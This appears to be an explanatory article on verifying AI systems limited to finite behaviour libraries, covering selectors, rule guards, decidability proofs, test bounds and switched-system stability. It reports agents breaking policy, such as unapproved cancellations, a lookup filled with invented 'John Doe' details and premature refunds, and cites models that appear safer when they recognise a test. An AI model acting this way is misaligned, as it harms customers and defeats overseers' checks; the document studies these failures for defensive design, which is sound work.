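# Limiting AI systems to a finite list of behaviours so that their safety can be verified

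## What it means to limit a system to a checkable list of behaviours

Some AI systems can only do things that appear on a fixed list. The list may contain set replies, predefined actions, stored manoeuvres, separate expert modules or written rules, and the system chooses among them. Engineers build systems this way mainly for safety. Nobody can read everything that an open-ended language model might write, but a person or a program can check every item on a list and remove the bad ones before the system runs. Whether this works depends on details of the list, most of which can be shown with a small example.

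Take an online furniture shop with a customer-service assistant. A language model reads the customer's message but cannot write back in its own words. It can send one of twenty replies that the shop's staff approved in advance, or trigger one of four actions on the order that the customer has open on the page: show the tracking, resend the receipt, cancel the order, refund the order. Each of these twenty-four items is a *behaviour mode*. The complete list of them is the *library*. The component that picks a mode for the situation at hand, here the language model, is the *selector*. (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call this arrangement the action-selector pattern.)

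To check the library, the shop first needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what counts as safe behaviour. "Never refund an order that nobody has paid for" is precise enough, while "treat customers well" is too vague. An order can be unpaid, paid, dispatched, delivered, cancelled or refunded. These six states and the twenty-four modes make 144 combinations, and a short program can try them all. It will find that the refund action, applied to an unpaid order, sends out money that the shop never received. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes such a counterexample, a concrete run that breaks the property, as the typical result when a system fails its check. The developers add a condition to the refund action and run the program again, and this time all 144 combinations pass. This is *verification*, a proof or exhaustive check that covers every case within stated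 assumptions. One assumption here is that the order database has the right payment status, and the check guarantees nothing if it doesn't.

Those 144 combinations do not include the customer's message. This makes the design attractive, since any message, however strange or hostile, leads to one of them. But checking them does not establish that the selector will choose the right mode for a given message. A *selection error* occurs when the selector chooses a mode that is on the list and passed its check but is wrong for the situation, such as cancelling an order when the customer asked how to return a chair. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a non-refundable reservation. The cancellation succeeds because the tool accepts any well-formed request. Such errors can be very common. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran a fairly small language model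 as an unguarded airline agent in simulation, and 66.3% of its state-changing actions broke the written policy (36.8% on a looser reading of the clause about customer confirmation).

Testing differs from verification because a tester who sends the assistant a thousand messages learns only about those thousand. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that a system known only to have run for some number of hours without failing has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Airliners need a critical failure rate no worse than one in a billion hours, so testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running at once, it would take more than a century. A furniture shop can tolerate far more failures than an airline can, but its customers' messages will not resemble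 a random sample of test messages, and some customers will look for weak spots. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that users found ways around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of detailed evaluation.

### Four designs

A *rule bank* is a set of if-then rules, such as "if the order is unpaid, block the refund" or "if the customer mentions an injury, send reply 14". The rules are fixed, and only the facts that trigger them change between conversations. Yu, Kim and Choi had a language model turn written airline and retail policies into such rules, which then allow or block each action that an AI agent proposes. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had authenticated, including the two look-up tools used for authentication,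 so no conversation could proceed. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate airline rules and 13% of the retail ones, so a rule that is easy to read may still not work. The finished rule bank also restricts only the agent's actions, not what it writes to the customer.

*Routed experts* are separate modules, each for one kind of job. A *router*, which is a selector trained on data, sends every input to one or more of them. The shop might have one module for deliveries, one for returns and one for complaints. (Mixture-of-experts language models put a similar layout inside a single network.) The set of modules is fixed, but what each module does with its input can be quite open-ended. A behaviour mode here is therefore a whole policy, a way of acting in every situation the module meets, and verifying even one may be a large job. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial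 Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes the hope behind modular designs, which is that guarantees about individual components might combine, according to how the components connect, into guarantees about the whole. However, Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many of the worst accidents in complex systems, including Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, wholly or partly to components that worked as required but interacted in ways nobody foresaw.

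With a *fixed policy library*, engineers store complete control laws or manoeuvres in advance, and the selector chooses only their order and timing. A drone's library might contain hover, climb, follow a path and land. Such a library often includes a *fallback mode*, a simple, verified behaviour for moments when the system cannot show that any other mode is safe. The drone could land, and the shop assistant could send a reply that hands the customer over to a person. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) builds a software equivalent for customer-service agents. Its library holds sub-plans such as "cancel a reservation", each with a contract that states what the sub-plan needs at the start and what it guarantees at the end (here, that the cancellation goes through or the agent safely declines it). A planner can string sub-plans together, and a verifier can check the result from the contracts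 without re-examining each sub-plan.

*Templates* are fixed texts or commands with blanks, called slots, that the system fills in at run time, as in "Your order ___ will arrive on ___." No shop can approve a separate reply for every delivery date, so some slots are hard to avoid. They need not do much damage if a program can check what goes into them. The agent in *LedgerAgent* (2026) has a refund command with a slot for where the money goes. In one conversation, the agent filled in a credit card that had not paid for the order. A check compared the card with the payment methods on record and blocked the command before it ran.

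### Why finite is not enough

All these libraries are finite, but so is nearly everything else that runs on a computer. Every digital computer has finitely many states, and a language model with a cap on the length of its output has finitely many outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a cap of 100 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible replies. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) writes that "finite does not mean feasible". A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* states, and a checker that is always right needs on the order of 2^*m* steps in the worst case. A machine with 300 bits of memory, less than 40 bytes, has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

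Without limits on time and memory, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that capping an agent's context, stored values and running time makes the question decidable, provided that a program can recognise each dangerous action. They also prove that answering it remains intractable in the worst case.

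A list helps only if it is short enough to go through, or regular enough that one argument covers many items. Somebody must also be able to state the effect of each item. A library with the single mode "answer the customer's question" can't be checked, because nobody can state what effect that mode will have. Even fixed wording can have different effects in different contexts. The reply "Yes, that's fine" is harmless after "Can I pay by card?" but dangerous after "Can I stand on this glass table to change a bulb?"

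Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish claims about inputs and outputs from claims about inputs and outcomes. The second kind needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. "The refund goes to the card that paid" needs only a small one, covering orders and payments. Their hard case is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts outside the conversation. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) makes the related criticism that layered safety designs treat an agent's intentions as if they were its actions or their outcomes. The same criticism applies to any library whose items have reassuring names but effects that nobody has precisely specified.

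A single free-text slot makes the list too long to check. Suppose the shop adds a twenty-first reply, "Thank you for your message. ___". If the slot takes up to 100 tokens, this reply adds about 10^470 items to the library. The assistant can now promise a discount, insult the customer or give wrong instructions for fixing a wardrobe to a wall, even though the twenty older replies are as safe as before.

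Narrower slots can fail too. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports a simulated retail conversation in which the customer did not want to share personal details. The agent ran a permitted look-up by name and postcode anyway, filling the slots with "John Doe" and "12345". The simulated shop accepted these and gave the agent access to an account. The action was on the list and the slots had the right format, but access should have depended on whether the details came from the customer, which a format check cannot establish.

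### One decision and a whole run

"The refund goes to the card that paid" is a *single-decision property*, a claim about one output for one input. Control engineers call this an open-loop property. A *whole-run property*, or closed-loop property, is a claim about everything that happens as the system and its surroundings act on each other over time. An example for the shop is that the assistant never refunds more than £500 to one account in a month. A £40 refund for a lamp is within that limit. Fifty refunds of that size to the same account in a month, each for a different order, would total £2,000 and break the limit, even though each refund passes all the single-decision checks.

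Checking every possible run is infeasible even for this tiny library, because twenty-four modes allow about 10^69 different sequences of fifty steps. The usual solution is to find an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves, so that it always holds. The shop keeps a running total for each account and allows a refund only if the new total would be £500 or less. The total starts each month at zero and no permitted step takes it past £500, so it stays within that limit however many steps are taken and whatever the selector chooses.

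Real customer-service policies include both rules about single actions and rules about sequences of actions. He and colleagues write contracts for single actions and separate policies for sequences, such as a rule that the agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not flown any part of it. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe an agent that looked up an order and told the customer what was in it. The look-up itself was fine, but the agent had skipped the identity check that should have come first.

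Telling the selector the right order of steps is a much weaker safeguard than enforcing it. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent had to open a ticket, offer an extension and offer a service credit before it could give a refund. Three agent designs that relied only on instructions refunded too early in 9, 18 and 5 of 30 trials. Two designs with a guard outside the model that checked the order of steps never did. However, in one of the guarded designs, the agent never completed the task in four of the twelve trials where the guard stepped in.

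### Three questions, and the evidence for them

Three questions follow for any system of this kind:

1. What can anyone verify about it, for single decisions and for whole runs?
2. What is the *capability cost*, the performance lost compared with an unrestricted system on the same task?
3. Does the selector become the part that nobody can check?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a chatbot with a list of allowed requests, like the shop assistant, will turn away harmless requests that its developers did not think of. They add that an attacker may still manipulate the step that matches a message to the list, but can then only choose among approved items. How useful that is to the attacker depends on what the items can do.

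Mathematical proofs cover every case of an idealised system. They can show that some check must be slow, or that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, but not how often either problem occurs in practice. For any fixed length of test, for example, some program will misbehave only after the test has ended, yet in Pérez-Acle's work a test of 128 steps missed no violations among 2.2 million randomly generated programs. The same work gives a rough idea of how much capability is lost by restricting very small machines. A crude list that admits only machines with no forbidden instruction anywhere accepted 71.9% of the harmless machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

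Formal verification of real controllers is most relevant to the first question because it deals with designs people mean to use. Its results depend on engineers' written assumptions about sensors, operators and surroundings. A successful proof does not show what an unrestricted controller would have achieved.

Experiments with language models are better suited to measuring how much capability a restriction removes, since researchers can run the same model with and without it. Sometimes they find no loss. When Kamath and colleagues enforced their rules on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% and task success rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. However, they counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it within the policy, which favours the restricted agent, and the 100% covers only rules that somebody had written down. Any such experiment also tests only a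 sample of tasks, so it has the same limits as other testing.

Studies of routers and rule lists address the third question. They can measure how often a selector picks the wrong mode and how easily an adversary can make it do so. The harm from a wrong pick depends on the library, and these studies may not examine the library.

Only the record of systems in service can show whether the assumptions that nobody wrote down hold. This evidence accumulates slowly and is hard to interpret. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, ten years without a failure support no more than an even chance of ten more, unless there is some independent reason to trust the design. A clean record may also be due as much to the people working around the system as to its list of behaviours.

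## Proofs about what can be checked when behaviour is finite

A short program could check the furniture shop's assistant because the shop's engineers had decided in advance what the assistant could do. Working out whether an arbitrary program is safe is much harder. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no single method can do this for every program. People have used his theorem to argue both that nobody can verify advanced AI and that engineers should build AI only from parts they have already verified.

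### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about properties of what a program does, such as never refunding an unpaid order, rather than properties of its code, such as having fewer than a thousand lines, which anyone can check by counting. A behavioural property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial behavioural property, no program can take an arbitrary program as input and always work out, in finite time, whether that program has the property.

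The proof builds on Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose the shop had a perfect refund checker. For any program A, someone could write a new program that runs A and then, if A stops, refunds an unpaid order. The new program breaks the refund rule exactly when A stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program A stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. The same construction works for other behavioural properties, with another behaviour in place of the refund.

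*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains Turing's result with a librarian whose catalogue states whether each book will have a sequel. One author announces in his book that he will look up its entry and do the opposite, so the catalogue's prediction for that book is always wrong. A program can do the same to a safety checker by running it on its own code, then misbehaving if the verdict is "safe" and behaving well if the verdict is "unsafe".

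Ordinary-looking programs can be just as hard to judge. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and it was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. The program passed every test of up to a million steps. But it is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so proving it safe would prove the conjecture.

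Watching a program for long enough will reveal any violation of a prohibition like this one, but no amount of watching can show that the program will never violate it. Pérez-Acle therefore recommends writing requirements, where possible, as something the program visibly does. "Record an identity check before touching the account" is such a requirement, because a finite record can show that the program met it, and nothing the program does later can change that.

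An engineer does not need a verdict on every possible program, so it is easy to read too much into these results. Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that ensuring the safety of a sufficiently complex AI is mathematically impossible. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not rule out practical work on the foundations of safety. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can work perfectly if it has a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. The Linux kernel does something similar with eBPF, a system for small add-on programs. It admits only the add-ons it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that would have been harmless.

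### Building from proven parts

Melo and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. They start with a finite set of models proved to have the desired property and operations proved to preserve it. Any system built from these models in finitely many operations then has the property too, just as starting from 2 and repeatedly adding 2 gives only even numbers. These systems form an infinite but *enumerable* class, which means that a program could list them one after another. The steps used to build each system also serve as a proof that it has the property.

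Halting is the property worked through in detail. An ordinary neural network consists of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions. Each of these takes a finite time, as does any finite chain of them, so the network always stops and gives an answer.

This makes its behaviour *decidable*, meaning that some method will always settle the question in finite time. Suppose the input is *L* bits long, so there are 2^*L* possible inputs. Melo and colleagues assume a *judge function*, a program that takes an input and the network's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. The checker runs the network on every input and passes each result to the judge. With a 20-bit sensor reading, this takes about a million runs, which is easy. (Engineers have made similar exhaustive checks, over a grid of situations, for aircraft collision-avoidance software.) A customer message of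 100 characters, at 8 bits each, has about 10^241 possible values. Melo and colleagues accept that checking all inputs is intractable. They mention a possible shortcut, which is to check regions of inputs that the network treats in the same way instead of individual inputs.

They prefer a filter that runs while the system is in use. The judge checks each output before it leaves the system. If the judge accepts the output, it goes out unchanged. Otherwise, the system replaces it with one that the judge is known to accept. In the shop, the replacement could be the reply that hands the customer over to a person. The guarantee holds however badly the network behaves, so nobody needs to understand the network. The filter adds running time, and it reduces accuracy somewhat because a replacement is often not what the user needed.

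How much this guarantees depends on the judge. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. The network could output 1.3, which is not a probability, so a filter forces every output into the range from 0 to 1. The outputs are then valid probabilities, but the network may still assign a 99% probability of "cat" to a picture of a dog.

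The filter also needs an acceptable replacement for every input. Melo and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of the judge, but such a replacement does not always exist. For example, a drone already too close to a wall may have no safe manoeuvre left. A finite library makes it easier to check in advance that a replacement exists. The shop can confirm that its hand-over reply is always available by testing it against only six order states.

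### What happens in a loop

A network that always stops can be part of a system that runs forever. A language model produces one token at a time until it produces an end marker. Nothing guarantees that it ever will, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of tokens. An AI agent adds a loop around the model, in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. The judge's approval of one output is a single-decision property and does not carry over to the whole run. If the agent never finishes, there may be no final output for the judge to examine.

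Melo and colleagues propose to cap the outer loop as well. A counter could force the agent, after a set number of steps, into a final state that no later input can make it leave. They also suggest giving the system a utility function with a penalty that grows over time until it exceeds anything the system could gain by continuing. The counter is more reliable, because the penalty stops the system only if it maximises the utility function it was given, which is part of what needs verifying.

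One proposal is to keep the total number of states closer to 2^80 than to 2^1,000,000, with only about 2^5, or 32, final states so that a group of specialists can study each one carefully. Studying 32 final states is realistic, but checking all 2^80 states would take a million computers about 38 years, even if each checked a billion states per second.

Agents reach this size quickly. If an agent's context (everything it can currently see) has room for ten entries and each entry can take 256 values, there are 2^80 possible full contexts. Franco and Gershenson prove that a verifier that can only run the agent, without reading its code, must check all of them in the worst case. They also show that if the verifier can read the code, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can still take exponentially long.

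Inspecting 32 final states also doesn't show how the agent reached them. Every conversation with the shop's assistant might end in one of two harmless states, "closed" or "handed to a person", even if the assistant sent out fifty refunds along the way. The specialists would need a separate argument about the whole run.

Some tools should not be on the list of proven operations. Franco and Gershenson consider an agent that can use only approved tools, where one is an interpreter (a tool that runs whatever program it receives) and another may never finish. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every input, whether the agent will end up running a dangerous program through the interpreter, because the danger lies in the data the agent gives the interpreter rather than in its choice of tool. A mode called "run this script" therefore has the same defect as a reply with a free-text slot,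 but the consequences can be much worse.

### Does a later impossibility proof refute this?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that restricting AI systems to finite, halting machines does not solve the problem. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, and it can represent, for example, a computer's memory cells and how they change over time.

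This proof also relies on the halting problem. For any program, one can write a statement that describes a complete run as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. The first row holds the starting contents, each later row follows from the one above it by the program's rules, and in some row the program has stopped. A finite grid fits this description exactly when the program stops, so the statement "no finite grid fits" is true in every finite structure exactly when the program runs forever. An algorithm that could list every statement true in all finite structures would solve the halting problem, because running it alongside the program would eventually show either that the program stops or that its "no finite grid fits" statement is on the list.

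Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. Exhaustive search will settle whether a single fixed configuration is safe, but the search may take too long to finish. For example, the rules of chess are completely known, but nobody can go through all of its roughly 10^44 positions.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every property, but particular properties can still be proved for systems of every size. The invariant behind the shop's £500 refund limit, for example, holds however many accounts the database has.

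Gumbau Mezquita then considers systems that rewrite themselves, using a rule that takes the current program and produces the next one. If the result depends only on what the current program does, not on how its code is written, then whether the program will keep its safety status after the next rewrite is itself a behavioural property of that program. If some programs have this property and others lack it, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide it for all programs. Gumbau Mezquita infers that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

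The theorem does not support that inference in general, as an example from the same work shows. In the example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input. The rewriting rule keeps the program's answer to input 0 and deletes all its other answers, so every safe program becomes unsafe at the first rewrite. Anyone who knows that the program is safe now can therefore predict that it will become unsafe, but whether it is safe now is undecidable. The inference does hold for a system that may write any program as its successor, because judging the successor is then Rice's original problem. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply to a system that can make only a small, fixed set of changes, although such a system gives up some capacity to improve itself.

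The two works are compatible on most points. Melo and colleagues write that many AI systems cannot be proved either aligned or misaligned, and they propose using only the ones that can, although Gumbau Mezquita treats them as seeking a guarantee for all finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that a fixed finite system is decidable, and Melo and colleagues agree that deciding it may take too long. Melo and colleagues also want the system to reach a final state that no input can make it leave, which would ensure that it stops changing. The two works come closest to conflict over networks that keep adjusting their own weights while in use. Melo and colleagues hope to design such networks so that the adjustments settle down within a bounded number of steps. Until then, a certificate has to cover every version the network might pass through.

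Gumbau Mezquita's results allow certification when the library is frozen. Adding to the library or retraining the system produces a new system, which the old certificate does not automatically cover. How much work this creates depends on what was certified. If the shop adds a twenty-first reply, there are six new combinations of reply and order state to check, and the other 144 results still stand. Properties of whole runs may need a fresh proof, because the new reply can follow or precede any of the old modes. Retraining the language model that picks the modes does not affect the 144 results, because they hold whichever mode it picks. But a certificate that the assistant never cancels an order when the customer only asked a question depends on how the model picks modes, so it would lapse every time somebody retrained the model.

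Rechecking also takes time, so a new version that starts work before the check is complete runs for a while without a valid certificate. Gumbau Mezquita calls this an uncertified window, and the only way to avoid it is to make the system wait.

### What a short list adds to testing

When a proof is out of reach, a short list can still make test results more informative, though by less than one might expect. Suppose that a company has *k* policies and tests each on *n* independent runs. It wants to be confident that none of them is much worse than its test results suggest. For a single policy, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the tests understate the true failure rate by more than a margin *e*. That chance is at most exp(−2*ne*²). With *k* policies, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most *k* times as large. Setting the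 total equal to a small number *d* and solving for *e* gives

*e* = √( ln(*k*/*d*) / (2*n*) ).

So with probability at least 1 − *d*, no policy's true failure rate exceeds its measured rate by more than *e*. The table applies this to 1,000 runs per policy at 99% confidence (*d* = 0.01). The third column uses a tighter formula, ln(*k*/*d*)/*n*, valid for policies that never failed in testing.

| Number of policies | Margin above the measured failure rate | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures | Total test runs |
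|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 0.062 | 0.008 | 20,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.085 | 0.015 | 20 million |

(A margin that covers errors in both directions is slightly wider, at 0.064 for 20 policies and 0.087 for 20,000.)

Making the library a thousand times longer raises the margin only from 6.2 to 8.5 percentage points, because the formula uses the logarithm of *k*. A short list mainly reduces the number of runs, shown in the last column. Twenty thousand runs may be feasible in cases where 20 million are not.

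The size of the list matters because the company can pick whichever policy did best in the tests. This favours policies that were lucky, and the formula allows for that. If the company instead used the same 1,000 runs to choose among all possible settings of a network with a million 32-bit parameters, the margin would be about 105, which is meaningless because a failure rate cannot exceed 1. But a network that is fixed before the tests begin counts as a single policy, however large it is, and has the margin in the first row. An open-ended system can therefore have a statistical guarantee too, provided that nobody tunes it on the test runs.

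The bound is much weaker when a selector switches between policies during use. Each measured rate is an average over all the test situations, and the selector might choose a policy in exactly those situations where it fails. Suppose twenty modes each complete 1,000 runs without a failure. Each may still fail in up to 0.8% of situations, and those situations may differ from mode to mode. A selector that always made the worst choice could then fail in up to about 15% of situations. To rule this out, the company has to test the selector and the library together, as one policy.

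All these figures assume that the test runs come from the same population as the situations the system will meet in use. Customers' questions change over time, and an attacker who finds one message that works will send it repeatedly, so a failure that was rare in testing can become common. The system may also behave differently during testing. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that a model that recognises a test can appear safer than it is. More runs of the same kind do not correct for these problems.

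Testing can fail completely when a system keeps changing. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of versions in which each one handles every input in the current test set correctly and every other input wrongly. The test set grows by one input with each version, so every version scores 100% but fails on the next input to be added. Such a system is unlikely to arise by accident, but it shows that a long history of perfect scores does not logically rule out constant failure just outside the tests.

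### What the proofs take for granted

A proof about a finite system applies to the real system only if that system matches the mathematical description used in the proof. Franco and Gershenson show that removing any one of their three caps (on context, stored values and running time) makes safety undecidable again. A developer who lets one tool run without a time limit may therefore fail to notice that the proof no longer applies.

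The most important assumption is that the specification is right. Melo and colleagues assume that a correct judge function exists, and they say that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. Their filter would enforce a mistaken judgement as reliably as a correct one. They point out that the same procedure can turn any halting program into a provably misaligned one.

Großmann gives several reasons why specifications go wrong. People disagree about what an AI system should do, and designers often do not know what people want or what an action will lead to. The target also changes, partly because AI systems influence the preferences people later judge them by. Großmann accepts that narrow targets can be specified, such as restricting an agent to approved actions. This is the strongest argument for a finite library, because its designers only have to specify what a few items may do.

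Even then, whoever approves an item relies on facts that may change. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. The work is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction, but then the same help could be dangerous. The shop has a milder version of this problem. "Your order will arrive within three days" may be a good reply until the delivery drivers go on strike.

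A specification can also be incomplete from the start. Pérez-Acle describes the forbidden operation in his theorems as "a specified event, not a model of harm". Suppose the shop's assistant has passed its check against the rule about unpaid orders, and a customer receives a chair, keeps it and asks for the money back. The order is paid, so the rule allows the refund. The proof contains no error, but nobody specified that the customer has to return the chair first. Running the check again would not reveal the omission, because the refund satisfies the only rule being checked.

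## Proofs about combining behaviours that are each safe

Even if the specification is complete and every mode in a library has passed its check, the system can still fail, because the selector runs modes one after another and a sequence can have effects that no single mode has. Checking every sequence individually is impractical, since twenty modes allow 20^10, or about 10^13, sequences of ten steps.

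A guarantee about whole runs therefore needs an argument that covers all sequences of behaviours at once. Control theorists have worked on such arguments for decades in the study of *switched systems*, which are sets of control modes with a rule for switching between them. *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) divides the subject into three problems: showing that a system is stable under every order of switching, showing that it is stable under some useful class of orders, and constructing an order that makes it stable.

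### Two modes that are safe only apart

Imagine a drone with two errors, *x* metres to the side of its planned path and *y* metres above or below it. It has two modes. Mode A corrects the height but pushes the drone sideways as it does so. Mode B corrects the sideways error but disturbs the height. In one step they change the errors as follows:

- Mode A: new *x* = 0.5*x* + 2*y*, new *y* = 0.5*y*
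- Mode B: new *x* = 0.5*x*, new *y* = 2*x* + 0.5*y*

As matrices, the modes are A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and B = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]. Both eigenvalues of each matrix are 0.5, so a drone that stays in either mode will, in the long run, roughly halve its errors at every step, and each mode passes its check. Under mode A, *y* soon becomes too small to affect *x* much, and then *x* shrinks towards zero too.

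The table follows a drone that starts on the path sideways but one metre too high.

| Steps taken | (*x*, *y*) using A every time | (*x*, *y*) using A and B in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 0.25) | (1, 4.25) |
| 4 | (1, 0.06) | (4.5, 19.1) |
| 6 | (0.4, 0.02) | (20.2, 85.5) |
| 20 | (0.0001, 0.000001) | (740,000, 3.1 million) |

Mode A turns a height error into a larger sideways error. Before that sideways error can fade, mode B turns it into a still larger height error. Each A-B pair multiplies the errors by about 4.49, the larger eigenvalue of the product of the two matrices.

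The safety of a library like this can depend entirely on the selector. *(Discrete-time) Switched systems* (Jungers, 2015) gives an example with two modes that each spiral slowly in towards the target. If the selector uses mode 2 when the two errors have the same sign and mode 1 otherwise, the errors shrink towards zero. The opposite rule makes them grow without limit. The paper also gives two modes that are each unstable, because one increases the first error by 10% a step and the other increases the second by 30%. Alternating between them roughly halves the errors every two steps. Checking each mode separately can therefore pass an unstable system or reject a stable one.

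Testing every schedule that repeats, such as ABAB or AABAAB, is not enough to show that the errors go to zero under every schedule. *Switched systems that are periodically stable may be unstable*, by Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov, proves that for some pairs of two-by-two matrices with the same triangular shape as A and B, every repeating schedule brings the errors to zero but some schedule that never repeats does not. *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, by Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), proves that no algorithm can determine, for every pair of matrices, whether the errors stay bounded under all orders. A library of two fully known modes can thus be as hard to verify as an arbitrary program. This doesn't contradict the earlier results about finite systems, because the errors here are real numbers and can take infinitely many values.

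These are worst cases, and many particular libraries are easy to analyse. But researchers have found this failure in an aircraft collision-avoidance controller that switches between neural networks, where some runs end in collision.

### Switching slowly

The drone leaves each mode too soon. If it stays in mode A for *k* steps, the errors change by the matrix 0.5^*k* × [[1, 4*k*], [0, 1]]. The repeated halving eventually outweighs the growth in 4*k*. After five steps, the drone's distance from its path is at most 0.63 times what it was, whatever mixture of errors it started with, and staying longer reduces it further. The same holds for mode B. So if the drone always stays in a mode for at least five steps, each stay reduces the distance, regardless of the order of the modes or the exact length of the stays. After ten stays, less than 1% of the original distance remains.

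Five steps is the shortest stay that works for this pair. With four steps in each mode, the errors still grow by about 0.8% every eight steps, which a short test could easily miss.

A minimum stay of this kind is called a *dwell time*. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, state that a long enough dwell time always exists when the modes are linear, as here, and each is stable. According to Hespanha's review of Daniel Liberzon's book *Switching Systems and Control*, the idea came from supervisory control, in which a supervisor switches between stored controllers instead of continuously tuning one. A dwell time suits a system with an untrustworthy selector, because a simple counter outside the selector can block any switch that comes too early.

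The guarantee still allows the distance to rise to 2.12 times its starting value within a block before it falls. A drone that starts one metre from its path will therefore always stay within 2.12 metres of it, but it could hit a wall two metres from the path. Stability means that errors stay small and eventually vanish, and the specification may require more than that.

A dwell time also makes the system slower to react. If a bird appears one step after the drone enters mode A, the drone has to wait four more steps before it can change mode. Designers could let the drone switch early once in an emergency, into a fallback mode that it then keeps. The errors would still die away, but they could first reach 4.49 times their starting size. More generally, Lin and Antsaklis describe an *average dwell time*, which allows a few quick switches as long as the system makes up for them by switching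 less often during the rest of the run.

### One measure for every mode

Some libraries need no restriction on switching. To prove that a single mode is stable, engineers usually look for a *Lyapunov function*, a number computed from the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. It behaves like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. A *common Lyapunov function* is a single function that decreases under every mode in the library. If one exists, it falls at each step whichever mode the selector picks, so the system is stable under every order of switching.

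Modes A and B cannot have a common Lyapunov function, since no number can fall at every step while the errors grow. But if an engineer reduces the sideways push in mode A, and the matching disturbance in mode B, from 2 to 0.5, each step in either mode cuts the drone's distance from its path by at least 19%. Distance is then a common Lyapunov function, and even a random or malicious choice of modes could not make the drone diverge. The critical strength for this pair is 0.75, below which both modes reduce the distance at every step and above which alternating between them makes the errors grow.

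These proofs take far less work than checking every sequence of modes. Engineers usually search for a quadratic function, a weighted sum of squares and products of the errors. Once they have a candidate, they check one matrix inequality for each mode, so a library of twenty modes needs twenty checks. Jungers gives a similar test for a library with a dwell time, with one inequality for each mode and one for each ordered pair of modes. That is 400 inequalities for twenty modes, compared with 10^13 sequences of ten steps.

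Finding a common Lyapunov function can be the hard part. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues (2007), in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, report that, for linear modes, one exists exactly when the system is stable under every switching order, but it may be arbitrarily complicated. Lin and Antsaklis give a pair of modes that is stable under every order but has no common quadratic Lyapunov function. An engineer who fails to find a simple function therefore can't conclude that the library is unsafe.

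When no common measure is found, each mode can have its own. *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) proves that the system will stay near its target if no mode increases its own measure while it runs, and if each mode's measure is lower whenever the system returns to that mode than when the system last left it. The second condition restricts the selector, but a guard can enforce it by storing one number per mode and refusing any switch that would violate it.

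### Invariants beyond control theory

A common Lyapunov function gives an invariant, because once its value is below some level, no mode can raise it above that level again. Invariants work just as well for systems that are not described by matrices. Engineers can check each mode separately, and if every mode preserves the condition, it stays true whatever order the system selects the modes in.

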